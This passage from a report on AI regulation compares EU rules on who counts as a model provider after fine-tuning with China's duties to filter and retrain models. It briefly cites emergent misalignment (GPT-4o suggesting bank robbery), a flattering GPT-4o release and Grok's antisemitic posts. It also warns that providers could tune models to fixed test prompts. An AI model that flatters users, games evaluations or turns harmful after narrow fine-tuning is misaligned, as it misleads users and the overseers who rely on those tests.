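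Those who cross the computing threshold generally have to document only their own modification and the data used for it, but if the original model had systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties. Few modifications currently use that much computing, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### Cheap changes with large effects

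In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg object that the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, the effect that appeared in GPT-4o after training on insecure code. The small Qwen model that learned from 30 examples to censor questions about Taiwan is also evidence for their view. The one-third rule also doesn't fit changes that involve no training, such as a new system prompt, a filter or a different set of retrieved documents.

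They illustrate the resulting gap with an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If only the original company counts as a provider, it isn't responsible for a change it did not make, and the organisation doesn't have to evaluate or reduce the new risks. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems may not help either, because a chatbot isn't automatically classed as one.

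Hacker and Holweg consider requiring every developer who fine-tunes a model to prove with thorough tests that the model's risks have not materially changed. This would fit the Act's focus on risk, but many small companies could not afford the tests. They therefore propose a test with two parts, either of which can make a developer a provider. The first is the Commission's compute threshold, and the second is a *consequence scan*, a structured but fairly simple review of what could go wrong. The scan draws on a method engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, how frequent and how easy to notice they are.

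Under this test, a chatbot that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive would not make its operator a provider, but one that retrieves documents from a nuclear oversight agency might. A system prompt would normally be harmless unless it told the model to deceive people or produce hate speech. Fine-tuning on news reports about named people could count as a substantial change because the model might invent accusations against them. The developer's duties would depend on the danger found, and the heaviest would apply only to systemic risks.

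Hacker and Holweg also limit their proposal. If a chatbot for factory maintenance relies on an outdated manual and a worker gets hurt, the fault lies in the product, not the model. They would leave such cases to liability law, because the Act's model evaluations might check the answers against the same outdated manual and miss the error.

The test corrects a weakness in the compute threshold, but it may miss the effect that motivates it. Someone reviewing the bad car advice that led GPT-4o to suggest bank robbery would probably have listed dangerous repairs as a risk, but not crime. Only tests on unrelated questions would reveal the problem, and those tests are part of the burden the proposal is meant to avoid.

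### Why draw the line at computing

The best argument for the threshold is that developers can apply it before they start. A company that plans to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens can calculate in a minute whether it will cross the threshold, and a regulator with the same figures will get the same result. Two reviewers doing a consequence scan could easily disagree about what counts as a major risk. Hacker and Holweg value the threshold as a clear line and keep it in their test.

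The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes about ten times as much computing on a model ten times as large. A fixed limit would therefore catch developers of large models for changes that developers of small models could make freely.

Computing is easy to measure, but it can be the wrong measure. An earlier draft of the guidelines also covered developers whose changes pushed a model over 10²⁵ operations in total, but the final section on modifications does not include that rule. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and a developer adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total passes the limit for systemic risk, but the developer would not count as a provider by the indicator because the addition is less than a third of the original.

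Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, give broader reasons for caution. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world and growing in number, so one set of duties is unlikely to suit them all. Regulation tends to burden the smallest developers most. Many downstream developers also know too little about the underlying model to find the risks their changes create. Yet they do much of the useful work of adapting models to fields such as health care.

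Williams and colleagues would start by issuing voluntary guidance and requiring original developers to reduce the risks of later modifications, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. They acknowledge that original developers cannot foresee every modification and might become too restrictive. If these measures fail, the regulator may have no power over the person who made the dangerous change. They therefore want governments to monitor downstream developers and prepare targeted duties for those who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

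This order is sensible for hosted models, because their providers can refuse a fine-tuning job or filter the result. It is less useful for open weights, because the original developer has few ways to control the model after publishing it. A duty on downstream developers that depends on how dangerous their changes are would be most useful for open weights, but also hardest to enforce there.

### Three triggers for disclosing a change

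The one-third rule determines who is a provider, but not when an existing provider should tell others about an update. Abraham and Bucknall, who compiled the Silent Updates Scorecard, propose three triggers for such notice, covering changes to the software around a model as well as to its weights.

A *capability trigger* would require the provider to repeat its full safety evaluation when an update changes benchmark scores or refusals by more than a set amount, or gives the model a new dangerous ability. A *drift trigger* would require the provider to update its documentation when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change noticeably, for instance because the model stops following a required format. A *component trigger* would require the provider to publicly log any change to a system prompt, filter, search tool, routing rule or similar part within a fixed period, even if nobody had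 yet measured an effect.

The component trigger would have covered the system update that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The flattering version of GPT-4o might have set off the drift trigger if the fixed prompts included the kind of conversation in which it flattered people. A capability test could easily have missed the flattery, as OpenAI's launch tests did.

Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and do not settle which changes in behaviour matter most. They also warn that providers could tune a model to the fixed prompts while its answers to other prompts drift. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this problem. The triggers suit hosted models best, because a company that publishes weights doesn't know what others do with them.

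### China's duty to filter and retrain

The Chinese government put retraining into its rules much more directly. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI. If a provider discovered generated content that broke the rules, or a user reported it, Article 15 required the provider to filter the content and, "within three months", to use optimisation training or similar methods to prevent the model from generating it again.

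This would have been very hard to obey. The draft also required generated content to be true and accurate, so an invented date or quotation could have started the three-month period. No known method guarantees that a model will never repeat a false statement.

The final Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, are more flexible than the draft. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must "promptly" stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem with "measures such as model optimisation training". The words "such as" leave room for corrections that don't change the weights. The final text dropped the three-month deadline and the duty to prevent any repetition, and these duties apply only to illegal content. However, the provider must now report the problem to the authorities, which Article 15 of the draft did not require.

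In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee published more detailed requirements, known as TC260-003. Under these, providers should monitor their services, respond to safety problems with targeted fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and repeat their safety assessment after important model updates. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. A company can meet these targets with training, filters or both, since the service is judged by its answers. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

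Much of the pressure comes before launch, because services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file information with the regulator. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models with large batches of questions. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time and took months of guessing and adjusting to pass.

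Known enforcement after launch has mostly concerned access and content. In 2024 a district regulator in Chongqing suspended an AI writing site's writing function for 15 days and warned its operator because the site had produced prohibited material. In June 2025 the national regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed more than 960,000 pieces of content. Neither case is known to have included an order to retrain a model. Such orders may not be rare, though, because a company may retrain its model at an official's request without either of them announcing it.

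### Whom each law can reach

| | EU rules for general-purpose models | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | The company that first puts the model on the EU market | Anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including through an API |
| A downstream developer | Normally becomes a model provider only above the one-third line | Has the duty as soon as it offers such a service, even if it has trained nothing |
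| A foreign company | Has the same duties and usually needs a representative in the EU | Authorities can block a service that breaks the rules |
| A copy for internal use only | The Commission can make demands of the model's provider, but not of an ordinary user | Outside the scope if the public has no access |

If the bank offered its assistant to the public in China, it would be a provider there, even though it cannot change the weights of a hosted model. It could filter an illegal answer at once, but the model's maker would have to do any training. TC260-003 partly addresses this by requiring companies that use somebody else's base model to choose one the maker has filed with the authorities.

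Under the EU rules, fine-tuning its assistant would not normally make the bank a model provider. The company that trained the model would remain responsible for it, even without an office in Europe, unless it had clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. In that case, a business that built the model into a European product anyway would count as the provider, even if it could not retrain the model.

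Both laws can affect models used outside the places where they apply. The Interim Measures cover DeepSeek's public service in China but not a copy of R1 that an American host offers to Americans. Yet some of R1's political bias is in the weights, so the American copy has it too. Chinese law is a plausible reason DeepSeek trained R1 this way, although the company has not confirmed it. If the Commission made a provider retrain a model, and the provider chose to run one version worldwide, users outside the EU would also get the new weights.
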